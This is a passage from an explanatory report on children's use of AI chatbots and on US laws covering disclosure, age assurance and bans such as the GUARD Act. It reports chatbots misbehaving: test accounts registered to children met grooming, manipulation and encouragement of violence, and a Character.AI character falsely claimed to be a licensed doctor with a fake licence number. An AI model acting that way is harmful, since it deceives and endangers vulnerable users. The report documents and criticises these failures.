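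Studies that follow the same minors over time are rare. *AI Technology Panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Depression and anxiety in the first survey predicted dependence on AI in the second, but early dependence did not predict later mental-health problems. This supports the view that troubled children seek out AI, though the study covered AI in general and predates today's chatbots. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the influence runs both ways, with struggling children seeking help from AI that may then make things worse.

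### Researchers posing as children

Surveys depend on what children notice and are willing to report. Some campaign groups have instead opened accounts as children and recorded the replies.

In September 2025, two US groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*. Adult researchers using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions. Other categories included emotional manipulation and encouragement of violence.

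A month earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had published *Fake Friend*. Its researchers set up three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly to the model through OpenAI's interface for developers, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. That larger test is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats children, because the developer interface does not carry a 13-year-old's account details.

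Neither figure measures how often real children encounter harmful responses, because the researchers chose the characters and subjects and were looking for failures. A child might see no failures if they ask mostly about algebra, or more than the researchers did if they are in an intense role-play. The groups also decided for themselves what counted as harmful. The tests do show that the safeguards failed repeatedly for accounts that gave a child's age. That matters to a regulator, who may need to know only that a product can do something it should never do.

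The 2026 Common Sense survey asked children whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Among chatbot users, 17% said yes, and 8% said it had happened more than once. Only a third of those affected had told a trusted adult. The 17% figure may be too low, because a child may not recognise manipulation, or may enjoy it.

### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users

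The company with the most conversations has published one estimate from its own records. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

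The weekly figure covers users of all ages, and OpenAI did not say how many were minors. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

The estimate is also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged, because rare events are hard to count. If detection software wrongly flagged one user in every thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false cases, two-thirds of the published total. Software that missed people who hint at their plans would instead lower the figure.

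Even a perfect count of suicidal users would not show whether the chatbot contributed to their distress. McBain and colleagues (2025) note that 18% of US adolescents had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of them received no mental-health care. If hundreds of millions of people confide in a service, many of them will be suicidal, whatever effect the service has on them. The small percentage doesn't show that the product is safe either, since a chatbot could make matters worse for a large part of that 0.15%.

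### What Meta's internal rules allowed

On 14 August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, based on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations and to describe a child's attractiveness, but prohibited them from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

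Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. According to the document, its standards did not necessarily describe ideal replies.

The rules do not show how many children had such conversations, but they are a different kind of evidence from the test accounts. A company can respond to a bad transcript by saying that its model misbehaved in a way nobody intended. This is much harder to claim when its own staff had written that the behaviour was permissible.

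### Why minors may be more vulnerable, and what they may gain

Adolescents are usually considered more vulnerable because they are still learning to control impulses and judge other people's motives, and they care intensely about acceptance. The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents adds that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a chatbot tells them. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, only 35% of children correctly said that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, a quarter sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

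The claim that a given chatbot reply harms minors more than adults is reasonable, but it is mostly inference. Adults also overestimate chatbots, and the large experiments on flattery did not compare adults with children. There is stronger evidence that minors have different needs from adults.

Young people also report benefits from AI chatbots. Forty percent of young AI users have practised conversations or social skills with AI, as have 46% of the lonelier ones. McBain and colleagues suggest that people seeking advice are drawn to chatbots because the tools are cheap, immediate and seemingly private. In a survey of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* reports that 65% of these users said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide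 in. The foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that relief was common at first but did not reliably last, and that experiences were worse when AI replaced other care.

The 65% figure can support opposite policies. Barring these young people from chatbots may remove the only place where they talk about their troubles, but allowing them access leaves the most isolated users with nobody to notice when a conversation goes wrong. Much depends on whether the chatbot directs them to a person, and so far it often does not. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental-health support. Not all of these children needed it, but even among the lonelier ones the share was only 48%.

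### The data needed to estimate harm

The quantity that lawmakers would like to know is simple to write down:

extra cases = number of young users × (risk with the chatbot − risk without it)

Surveys give a fair estimate of how many young people use chatbots, but the difference in risk is harder to estimate. If 10 million teenagers used a product that raised their yearly risk of some serious outcome from 2.0% to 2.1%, there would be 10,000 extra cases a year. A study using the usual statistical standards would need more than 300,000 young people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The surveys above each have between about 1,000 and 16,000 respondents in total.

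Only operators hold records on that scale. Researchers would need them to provide a random sample of minors' conversations for independent reviewers to assess, because lawsuits and test accounts over-represent the bad ones. They would also need data on actual use by age and purpose. With consent and strong privacy protection, these data could be linked to repeated measures of the same children's health, beginning before they start using chatbots. Operators could also randomly vary a single feature, such as memory or reminders to take a break, among teenage users who agree to take part, and let outsiders analyse the results.

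Deaths are too rare for most studies of this kind, but researchers could compare the chatbot use of young people who died by suicide with that of similar young people who did not. They would need to account for earlier mental illness, because any link may only reflect distressed people seeking help. Researchers could also use the state laws that take effect at different times during 2027. If they start collecting the same measurements in every state now, they can compare changes in young people's health between states where a duty has come into force and states where it has not.

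## Disclosure rules: telling users that they are talking to a machine

One state duty that starts in 2027 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to software. Most of the other duties will be hard to measure, but an official can check this one by opening the app. The notice also costs almost nothing to add. It is much less clear whether it changes what users believe or do.

Disclosure laws require several kinds of message:

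- **An opening notice** tells the user that the chatbot is not human.
- **A reminder** repeats this during a long conversation.
- **A break prompt** suggests that the user stop for a while.
- **A suitability warning** tells users that companion chatbots may not be right for some minors.
- **An advertising label** identifies paid content. Utah's HB 452, a 2025 law on mental-health chatbots, requires them to identify advertisements and disclose any sponsorship.

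New York lawmakers have passed a bill that would require generative AI systems to warn users that the systems' outputs may be inaccurate, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*.

### The rules in New York and California

New York's law, S 3008C, took effect on 5 November 2025. Its notice rule, *§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires operators to give users a "clear and conspicuous notification" at the beginning of any interaction with an AI companion and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notification must state, verbally or in writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. Operators need not give the opening notice more than once a day.

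The rule protects both adults and children, whether or not they are confused about what the chatbot is. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), available in full in AGORA, lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, has different rules for different users:

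- **All users:** if a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is artificially generated and not human.
- **Users the operator knows are minors:** the operator must disclose that they are interacting with AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must also remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
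- **Anyone using the platform:** the operator must disclose, in the app, browser or other format, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

Under California's law, an adult who knows that a chatbot is a machine could talk to it all night without a reminder. An earlier draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required notices at the start and every three hours without limiting them to minors. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) calls the enacted law more limited and more focused on disclosure than its counterparts in Oregon and Washington.

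In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on children's internet use, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. One of them, SB 1119, replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires a notice that a child can understand, which the operator must repeat "periodically" during long sessions, but it does not set an interval. It also requires usage reminders and clear labels on all advertising that children see.

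These new duties begin on 1 July 2027. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January, the usual date for new California statutes, state law will not require regular reminders for minors during the six months in between.

### How often operators must remind users

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) and the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* all set the interval between disclosures at one hour for minors and three hours for adults.

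| Law | Adults | Minors | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S 3008C | At the start (once a day is enough), then every three hours | Same as adults | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person; no set interval | Every three hours, with a break prompt | January 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | At the start, then every three hours | At the start, then hourly | January 2027 |
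| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | A constant on-screen label, or a notice at the first conversation in 24 hours and then every three hours | A constant label, or the same opening notice and then hourly | January 2027 |
| Georgia, SB 540 | At the start, then every three hours | At the start, then hourly | July 2027 |

Connecticut's disclosure rule, like California's rule for adults, applies only if a reasonable user would mistake the chatbot for a human. The operator of an obviously artificial chatbot may therefore not have to tell users in Connecticut that it is a machine, however attached they become.

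States differ on what an operator must know about a user's age before the hourly interval applies. In Washington, it applies if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors. Georgia adds cases where the operator reasonably should have known. Connecticut's notice rule refers only to the user's actual age, so a company that guesses wrong could break it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* suggests that operators might apply the hourly interval to everyone. In Connecticut, they could also choose the constant label, which meets the requirement at any age.

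### A four-hour session under two laws

If a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot from 7 p.m. to 11 p.m., New York's 2025 law requires the operator to show notices at 7 p.m. and 10 p.m. The operator can skip the 7 p.m. notice if the teenager already saw the opening notice that morning.

A break in the conversation could remove the need for a second notice. If the teenager chats from 7 p.m. to 9.30 p.m. and again from 10 p.m. to 11.30 p.m., the operator can argue that these were separate interactions, each under three hours, because the law does not define when an interaction ends. On that reading, four hours of conversation could require only one notice, or none if the teenager had seen one earlier in the day.

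Washington's law would require notices at 7, 8, 9 and 10 p.m. during the unbroken session if the operator knew the user's age or aimed the chatbot at minors. If the teenager had signed up as an adult for a general-audience product, the notices would come only at 7 and 10 p.m., as in New York.

Neither law requires the chatbot to show a break prompt or end the conversation. California's SB 243 would require a break prompt by 10 p.m. Once SB 1119's duties begin, its default limit on children's sessions would end the conversation at 8 p.m. unless a parent had changed the setting. From 1 January 2027, a new New York law will also bar chatbots from pretending to be human with children, including this teenager, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

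Reminders based on session length also miss users who return often for short conversations. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every night spends about 243 hours with it in a year, but would see only the opening notice each night because no session reaches the one-hour mark.

### Whether reminders change anything

Notices can correct a user's belief that a chatbot is a person, or weaken a user's attachment to a chatbot they already know is a machine.

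New York Assemblymember Alex Bores defends the state's rule in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, saying that people know they are talking to AI but start treating it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". This is plausible but not yet established. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo are still calling for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how operators should word them, according to Michigan State University (2026).

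Indirect evidence suggests that disclosure may do little to protect users. The heavier users in the four-week ChatGPT trial knew they were talking to a chatbot and still depended on it. In the simulations of delusional spirals, even a warning about sycophancy did not remove the danger. A notice that the chatbot is not human is less helpful than such a warning, because it does not tell users that the chatbot may be flattering them.

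Research on gambling gives a rough idea of how often people stop when a message interrupts them. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied an online slot machine that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. Only 0.67% stopped after a plain message, compared with 1.39% after a message that also told players how unusual such long play was and corrected common mistakes about the odds. Some of those who stopped would presumably have done so anyway.

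Cigarette warnings have done better. In a 2016 trial by Noel Brewer and colleagues with 2,149 US smokers, 40% of those whose packs carried pictures of the harm smoking causes tried to quit within four weeks, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. A chatbot reminder like New York's describes the product without mentioning any risk, so it would probably have less effect.

Unlike warnings about gambling or smoking, a reminder that a companion chatbot is a machine may itself hurt the user. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else is available may not welcome a reminder that it isn't a person. The two researchers accept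 that reminders can help in some contexts, but say that wording and timing matter. Laestadius told The Independent that researchers need to find out when operators should pause the reminders.

New York requires operators to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and the rule allows no delay even if a user has just described suicidal thoughts. In that case, the operator must also refer the user to a crisis service. A legislature could allow a short delay in that situation and still require the routine reminder.

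Reminders may do more good than harm even if they distress some users. A 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries found that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier (reported by Hedrih, 2026, in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). If so, a reminder that upsets someone at first might still help over a year by weakening the habit. This is a guess, because the study did not test reminders.

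### The case for a cheap minimum rule

Critics have good reason to expect users to ignore the notices. A screenshot published by WUWM (2026) shows that ChatGPT's home page already describes the product as an AI chatbot in a line about terms and conditions. Probably few people read that line twice. Users are likely to start ignoring a daily notice too if it appears in the same place with the same wording.

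A notice can be worth having even if it helps only a few people, because it takes so little effort to provide. Some users may believe they are talking to a person, especially young children or people talking to a lifelike voice. A fixed rule also makes violations easy to prove, because an attorney general only has to show that the notice did not appear on time.

That reasoning supports a clear opening notice more than it supports frequent reminders. Someone who has understood the first notice learns nothing new from the fourth. The extra reminders would be justified only if they reduced attachment or time spent with the chatbot, which nobody has shown they do, and they carry most of the risk of distress.

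Stopping the chatbot from contradicting the notice is a more useful addition. A user who doubts the notice will probably ask the chatbot, whose answer may be more persuasive. Washington requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from telling any user that it is human. Connecticut's act contains nearly the same duty for users of all ages, although Tobey and colleagues write that Washington's law goes further than any other state's. Georgia limits the duty to minors.

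### False professional credentials

A user who knows a chatbot is a machine may still believe it has medical training or an official licence. Pennsylvania alleges that Character.AI gave users that impression. According to Michigan Public (2026), the state sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, on 1 May 2026 over a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient".

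The complaint alleges that a state investigator told Emilie about feeling sad and empty, and that the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess the need for medication, it allegedly replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also allegedly claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. The character had more than 45,000 interactions with users by mid-April 2026, according to the law firm Dechert's summary of the complaint.

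Pennsylvania argues that this was the unlawful practice of medicine, so its case relies on existing licensing law and does not need a chatbot statute. The Shapiro Administration wants a court order to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice.

Character.AI has said that it uses prominent disclaimers in every chat to warn users that characters are not real people, and that users should treat everything a character says as fiction and not rely on characters for professional advice. If both accounts are accurate, the user saw a general warning from the company and a specific, false assurance from the chatbot. Someone looking for help might reasonably give more weight to the licence number.

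A user created Emilie, which matters under some of the newer statutes. Georgia's law forbids an operator to "knowingly and intentionally cause or program" a chatbot to claim a professional licence. A company could argue that a user wrote the character's description and the model generated the rest. According to Tobey and colleagues, several other states also forbid operators to permit such claims. That wording makes it harder for a company to blame the user, particularly after someone has reported the character.

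Tobey and colleagues also count at least eight state laws that deal only with chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to. The three earliest take different approaches:

- **Utah's HB 452** permits mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before first use, after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks.
- **Nevada's AB 406** forbids AI providers to claim that their systems can provide professional mental health care. It also bans systems programmed to provide it.
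- **Illinois's HB 1806** reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients.

Utah assumes that a properly informed adult can decide whether to use the product. Illinois bans automated therapy even when the operator clearly discloses that it is automated. A ban protects people better from bad automated therapists, but it may also keep out good ones, and the state must decide when a supportive conversation becomes therapy. This question will come up most often with general-purpose chatbots, because many people discuss their mental health with them even though they aren't sold as therapy.

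A New York bill, S7263, would combine a notice with liability for what the chatbot does. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, points out that pretending to hold a professional licence is already a crime in New York, and argues that the same standard should apply to chatbots (Gonzalez, 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*).

New York's bill S07263 would require a notice in the same language the chatbot uses and in type at least as large as any other text on the website, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Dechert notes that giving the notice would not release the company from liability, so disclaimers like Character.AI's would not defeat a claim on their own. The bill has been with the Senate Rules Committee since 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

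## Age assurance and bans on access by minors

An hourly reminder for minors achieves little if the operator thinks a 15-year-old user is 25. Most state duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, or should know, about a user's age, and a company that never asks can often claim it didn't know. Age assurance removes that excuse and makes it possible to impose a stricter remedy, barring minors from a product altogether.

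### Five ways to establish an age

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails | How users evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or a ticked box | Whatever age the user gives | It believes everyone | Enter an earlier year of birth |
| Document check | An identity document or bank record, often with a selfie to match | A birth date, or a yes or no to "over 18" | It shuts out adults without papers | Borrow an adult's document or card |
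| Face estimation | A selfie or short video | An estimated age | It errs by several years, which matters most near the cut-off | Show it an older person's face |
| Prediction from behaviour | Account history and patterns of use | A score for how likely the user is to be a minor | It has little to go on with a new account | Use an adult's account |
| Device or app-store signal | An age that someone entered when setting up the device | An age range, sent to each app | It is wrong if nobody set it or the family shares the device | Use another device, or set one up as an adult |

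Self-declaration of age screens out children who give their real age, and it barely inconveniences adults. But many children under 13 use chatbots despite the usual minimum age, some of them presumably on a parent's account.

A document check is much harder to fool, but it proves only that the document's owner is an adult, not who is using the account a week later. If a company instead predicts age from behaviour, it can keep checking after sign-up and most users don't have to provide anything, but it has to analyse the habits of all its users, including adults.

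### What Yoti's 99.3% measures

Ambrose prefers face estimation to identity checks for privacy reasons, and reports that Yoti, a large provider, has a "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds. A reader could easily take this to mean the software can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old 99.3% of the time.

The figure is a true positive rate, the share of 13- to 17-year-olds whom the software places below a chosen age. Yoti has usually published such rates for cut-offs in the twenties, not for 18. The rate also leaves out adults, so software that classified everyone as a child would score 100%.

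Providers choose a cut-off above 18 because age estimates are imprecise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms in 2024. On one large set of photographs, the best was off by 3.1 years on average. Errors were generally larger for women's faces than for men's.

If a product's errors average 3.1 years and follow a bell curve centred on the true age, about 40% of people who have just turned 17 would pass as adults with a cut-off of 18. Raising the cut-off to 25 reduces that to 2%, but about 90% of 20-year-olds and 10% of 30-year-olds would then fail and need some other proof. These percentages are only illustrative, because the institute's average covers people of all ages and current software may well do better on teenagers. A vendor's catch rate for minors still means little without the cut-off and the share of young adults who fail.

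### What a threshold costs

The same trade-off applies to software that predicts age from behaviour. The software gives each user a score, and the operator sets the score above which it treats someone as a minor.

Take a service with 100 million users, of whom 10% are minors. Its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

- minors flagged: 10 million × 0.90 = 9 million
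- minors missed: 10 million × 0.10 = 1 million
- adults flagged: 90 million × 0.05 = 4.5 million

Even with a 5% error rate, a third of the 13.5 million users flagged as minors are adults, because the service has nine adults for every minor. If only 2% of users were minors, adults would make up 73% of the users the same software flagged.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The rates below, like those above, are invented, but any imperfect classifier has this tradeoff.

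| Threshold | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 75% of minors, misflags 1% of adults) | 7.5 million | 2.5 million | 0.9 million | 11% |
| Middle (90% and 5%) | 9 million | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| Strict (97% and 15%) | 9.7 million | 0.3 million | 13.5 million | 58% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting wrongly flags 2.4 more adults for each additional minor caught, while moving from the middle to the strict setting wrongly flags about 13 more. Wrongly flagging 13 adults per minor may be tolerable if they only get a chatbot that avoids sexual role-play until they send a selfie, but probably not if they lose accounts with years of conversations in them.

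The minors whom age checks miss matter out of proportion to their number, because they get the adult version, with none of the protections for children. Making the children's version stricter gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age, which offsets some of its benefit. If 5% of the 9 million flagged minors also got through the appeal process using someone else's document or face, another 450,000 would end up in the adult version.

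Most age-assurance errors will involve people close to 18. Mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult is less worrying than mistaking an 11-year-old for one, so the public would learn much more if operators reported error rates for each year of age instead of one figure for all minors.

### The gates that companies have built

OpenAI announced age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to Ambrose, the system combines account and behavioural signals, such as how long the account has existed and what times of day its owner is active. It places users it classifies as minors in an "under-18 experience" with more filters, and an adult placed there by mistake can get out with a face scan.

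This is a sensible way to use an unreliable classifier. Only adults flagged as minors have to prove their age, which is 4.5 million people in the example above, whereas a universal check would require proof from all 90 million. To judge the system, outsiders need to know what share of minors it misses and what share of adults it wrongly flags, and Ambrose's account includes neither figure. They also need to know how safe the under-18 version is, because age checks can't fix harmful answers like those ChatGPT gave to accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 tests.

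Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It reduced their daily time limits over a few weeks and ended the chats by late November. Teenagers could still use its characters in more structured features, such as interactive stories. The company identified minors by combining its own age model with outside checks.

Tech Oversight (2026), a group campaigning for a federal ban, points to Character.AI as proof that companies can already limit minors' access to companions. The example does show that limits are feasible, but their effect on teenagers is harder to know. Some may have stopped using companions, while others may have moved to a service with weaker safeguards, and Character.AI's count of minors would fall in either case. The campaign groups tested Character.AI before the company limited minors' access, so their tests cannot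 show whether the limits worked.

Meta chose a middle course and, by Ambrose's account, bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves.

### Letting the device report the user's age

If every chatbot checks ages separately, users have to prove their age to each one, and each check creates another store of personal data. An age signal from the user's device avoids both problems.

California enacted such a system in October 2025 with AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It works in three steps:

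1. Whoever sets up a device account enters the user's age or date of birth. For a child, this should be a parent.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.
3. An app's developer must request the range when someone downloads and opens the app. The law then generally treats the developer as knowing it.

The third step makes the law important for chatbots because California's SB 243 requires break reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors, and the signal gives the operator that knowledge whether or not it wants it. Nobody checks the age entered at the start, which is the system's weak point. The system also seems to leave out chatbots that people open in a web browser.

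The "child flag" that Ambrose proposes is even less burdensome. Congress would require operating systems to offer a setting that marks the user as underage, which parents could switch on during setup or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block users who have it, while adults would not have to do anything or reveal any information.

Because the flag is voluntary, it would miss many minors but misflag almost no adults. If parents set it for 60% of the 10 million minors in the example, it would miss 4 million. The flag would serve attentive families well and burden others very little, but it would leave out many of the children legislators worry about most, because parents who never open the settings menu are probably also less likely to notice what their children tell a chatbot at night.

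A federal bill from Representative Jake Auchincloss would require app stores to send age signals and let parents block downloads. A House subcommittee forwarded it in December 2025, but the House left it out of the KIDS Act, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

### California's veto and New York's new rule

On the day he signed AB 1043 and SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a much stricter bill that would have forbidden operators to offer a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, having sexually explicit conversations, and putting validation of the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

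Ambrose calls AB 1064 a ban. The bill was written as a safety standard, but the description is reasonable in practice because almost any chatbot built on a large language model is foreseeably capable of flattering a child. An operator's only safe course would have been to exclude children. A standard requiring reasonable measures, or setting a maximum failure rate in testing, would have let operators offer a children's version.

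New York's law of October 2026 bans a list of features for minors and relies on age assurance to determine who is a minor. LaCasse reports that providers must use several methods, at least one of which does not depend on government identification, and must delete users' age data after the check. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each.

The alternative to government identification helps adults who have none or do not want to show it to a chatbot company. The bill as introduced was stricter on this point. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*, it exempted chatbots whose operators could show, without demanding government identification, that minors did not use them.

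Deleting age data limits what a hacker can steal, but the definition of age data matters a great deal. An operator can erase a user's documents and still apply the right rules at the next login if it keeps the result, "adult" or "minor". If it had to erase the result too, it would need to check everyone again. Auditors also need some record of past decisions to measure how often the system is wrong.

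In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council argued that requiring age checks contradicted the bill's own "actual knowledge" standard. The two are in some tension, since a company that must check ages will gain knowledge it might otherwise have lacked. Legislators who add age checks to such a standard probably intend that effect.

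A second New York measure, the Safe by Design Act, requires social media, gaming and messaging platforms to turn off AI companion features by default for users they know to be minors, and requires parental approval for weaker settings, according to the legal tracker ungovr.

### The GUARD Act

The most prominent proposal for an outright ban is the federal GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 with Senator Richard Blumenthal among the co-sponsors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026, by 22 votes to 0 according to Medill News Service. More than 400 parents had written in support, Tech Oversight says, and the mothers of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer III attended the vote.

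The committee rewrote the bill first, and much of the commentary describes the older text. Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) reproduces both versions.

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported by the committee, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Users of any covered chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| What makes a chatbot a companion | Its design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | It behaves like a companion |
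| Notice that it is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The committee's text, published by the U.S. Congress, would require operators to freeze every existing companion account on the day the act took effect, 180 days after enactment. Each account would stay frozen until its owner proved they were an adult. New users would go through the same check, which operators would have to repeat "periodically". (The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* overstates this requirement, saying that users would face a check every time they talked to a companion.) Anyone the check identified as a minor could not use a companion, even with a parent's consent.

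Operators could accept government identification, or age information from a bank, device or app-store account if that information came from verified identification. They could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether someone is an adult, which could include face estimation. A typed birth date would not be enough. California's device signal would probably fail the federal test too, because it is based on an age that nobody has verified.

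The US Attorney General could seek up to $250,000 for each breach of these duties. The bill would also create two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. They would apply to companies that know, or recklessly ignore, that a chatbot they make available engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that it induces or coerces them into suicide, self-harm or serious violence. State attorneys general could sue only for orders to stop violations, and injured users would gain no new right to sue. The bill would leave in place state laws that are at least as protective.

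The new definition of a companion may cover more chatbots than its supporters suggest. Medill News Service reports that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT. But the committee's definition no longer depends on what the company intended, and it covers a chatbot that "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user" in a manner that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. A general-purpose assistant that responds warmly when someone confides in it every evening could well meet that definition.

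OpenAI would then have to check the age of every ChatGPT user or make the chatbot less warm towards those it had not checked. The second option might help, since it would reduce companion-like behaviour without collecting identity documents. But it could also lead the chatbot to change the subject when a teenager is in distress.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House has a companion bill, also called the *GUARD Act* (2026), but in June the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, and the two chambers have not reconciled their approaches to children's online safety. In *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, Mollenkamp (2026) reported on 17 November that senators hoped to pass child-safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. The measure already attached to the defence bill concerns lawsuits over child sexual exploitation, and the GUARD Act had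 apparently not reached a full Senate vote. If Congress does not pass the GUARD Act before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Privacy, anonymity and what minors would lose

Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill in committee but raised the privacy and security risks of its age checks as something to "fine tune". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill News Service that "age verification becomes a form of identity verification", which could deter people from political dissent or from asking about a sensitive medical problem.

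The objection is stronger for chatbots than for most websites because people tell chatbots so much. A leak that connected names to conversations about suicide or sexuality would do far more damage than a leaked list of visitors. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed images of identity documents from about 70,000 users through an outside contractor. Many of those users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age, and the 4.5 million misflagged adults in the example would be in the same position.

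The GUARD Act would require operators and their contractors to collect only the minimum data, encrypt it in transit, keep it no longer than reasonably necessary, and not share or sell it. A contractor can also confirm that a user is an adult without passing on a name. These rules would reduce the damage from a breach, but people who fear exposure would still have to trust companies to follow them, and some will stay away.

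Critics also argue that bans take useful tools from children. Senator Ted Cruz voted for the bill and then asked for changes, citing a Texas school that teaches with AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, predicted before the vote that companies facing large fines would not "parse small distinctions" and would block minors entirely. The committee's narrower text partly addresses this concern, since a homework tool that does not act like a companion needs no age check. But a company that cannot tell whether its product counts as a companion still has a strong reason to exclude minors.

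Ambrose adds that a ban removes support available at any hour, which would most hurt young people who have nobody else to confide in.

### How far *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* reaches

The First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech, and minors have rights under it too. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors.

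The outcome depended on how strictly the Court examined the law. The dissenting justices wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It requires a compelling government interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that minors have no right to see material obscene for them, that a state may therefore demand proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

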